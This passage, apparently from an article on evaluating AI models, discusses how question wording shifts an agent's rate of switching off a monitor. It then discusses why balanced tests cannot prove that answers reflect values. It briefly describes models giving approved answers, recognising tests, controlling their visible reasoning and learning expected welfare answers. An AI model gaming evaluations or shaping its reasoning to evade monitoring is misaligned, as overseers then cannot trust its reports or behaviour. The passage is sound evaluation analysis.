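A balanced average can also describe a situation that never occurs. If the agent's real software always asks "Do you leave the monitor on?" and prints "yes" first, the relevant switch-off rate is 38 percent, not the average of 22.5 percent. The developer should test the exact prompt the software uses, and could make the agent safer by changing it. If the software asked "Do you switch the monitor off?" instead, the same model would switch it off in 10 percent of cases.

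Balance doesn't show whether a model's answers reflect its values, either. A model that has learned to give approved answers can give them under both polarities and with every label. A model that recognises the test can do the same, so Anthropic's Mythos Preview card includes measurements of evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial check, because some models can control what it contains. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its extended thinking. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* raises a similar objection to that model's welfare results, which rest partly on test questions that the model seems to have become better at answering in the expected way.
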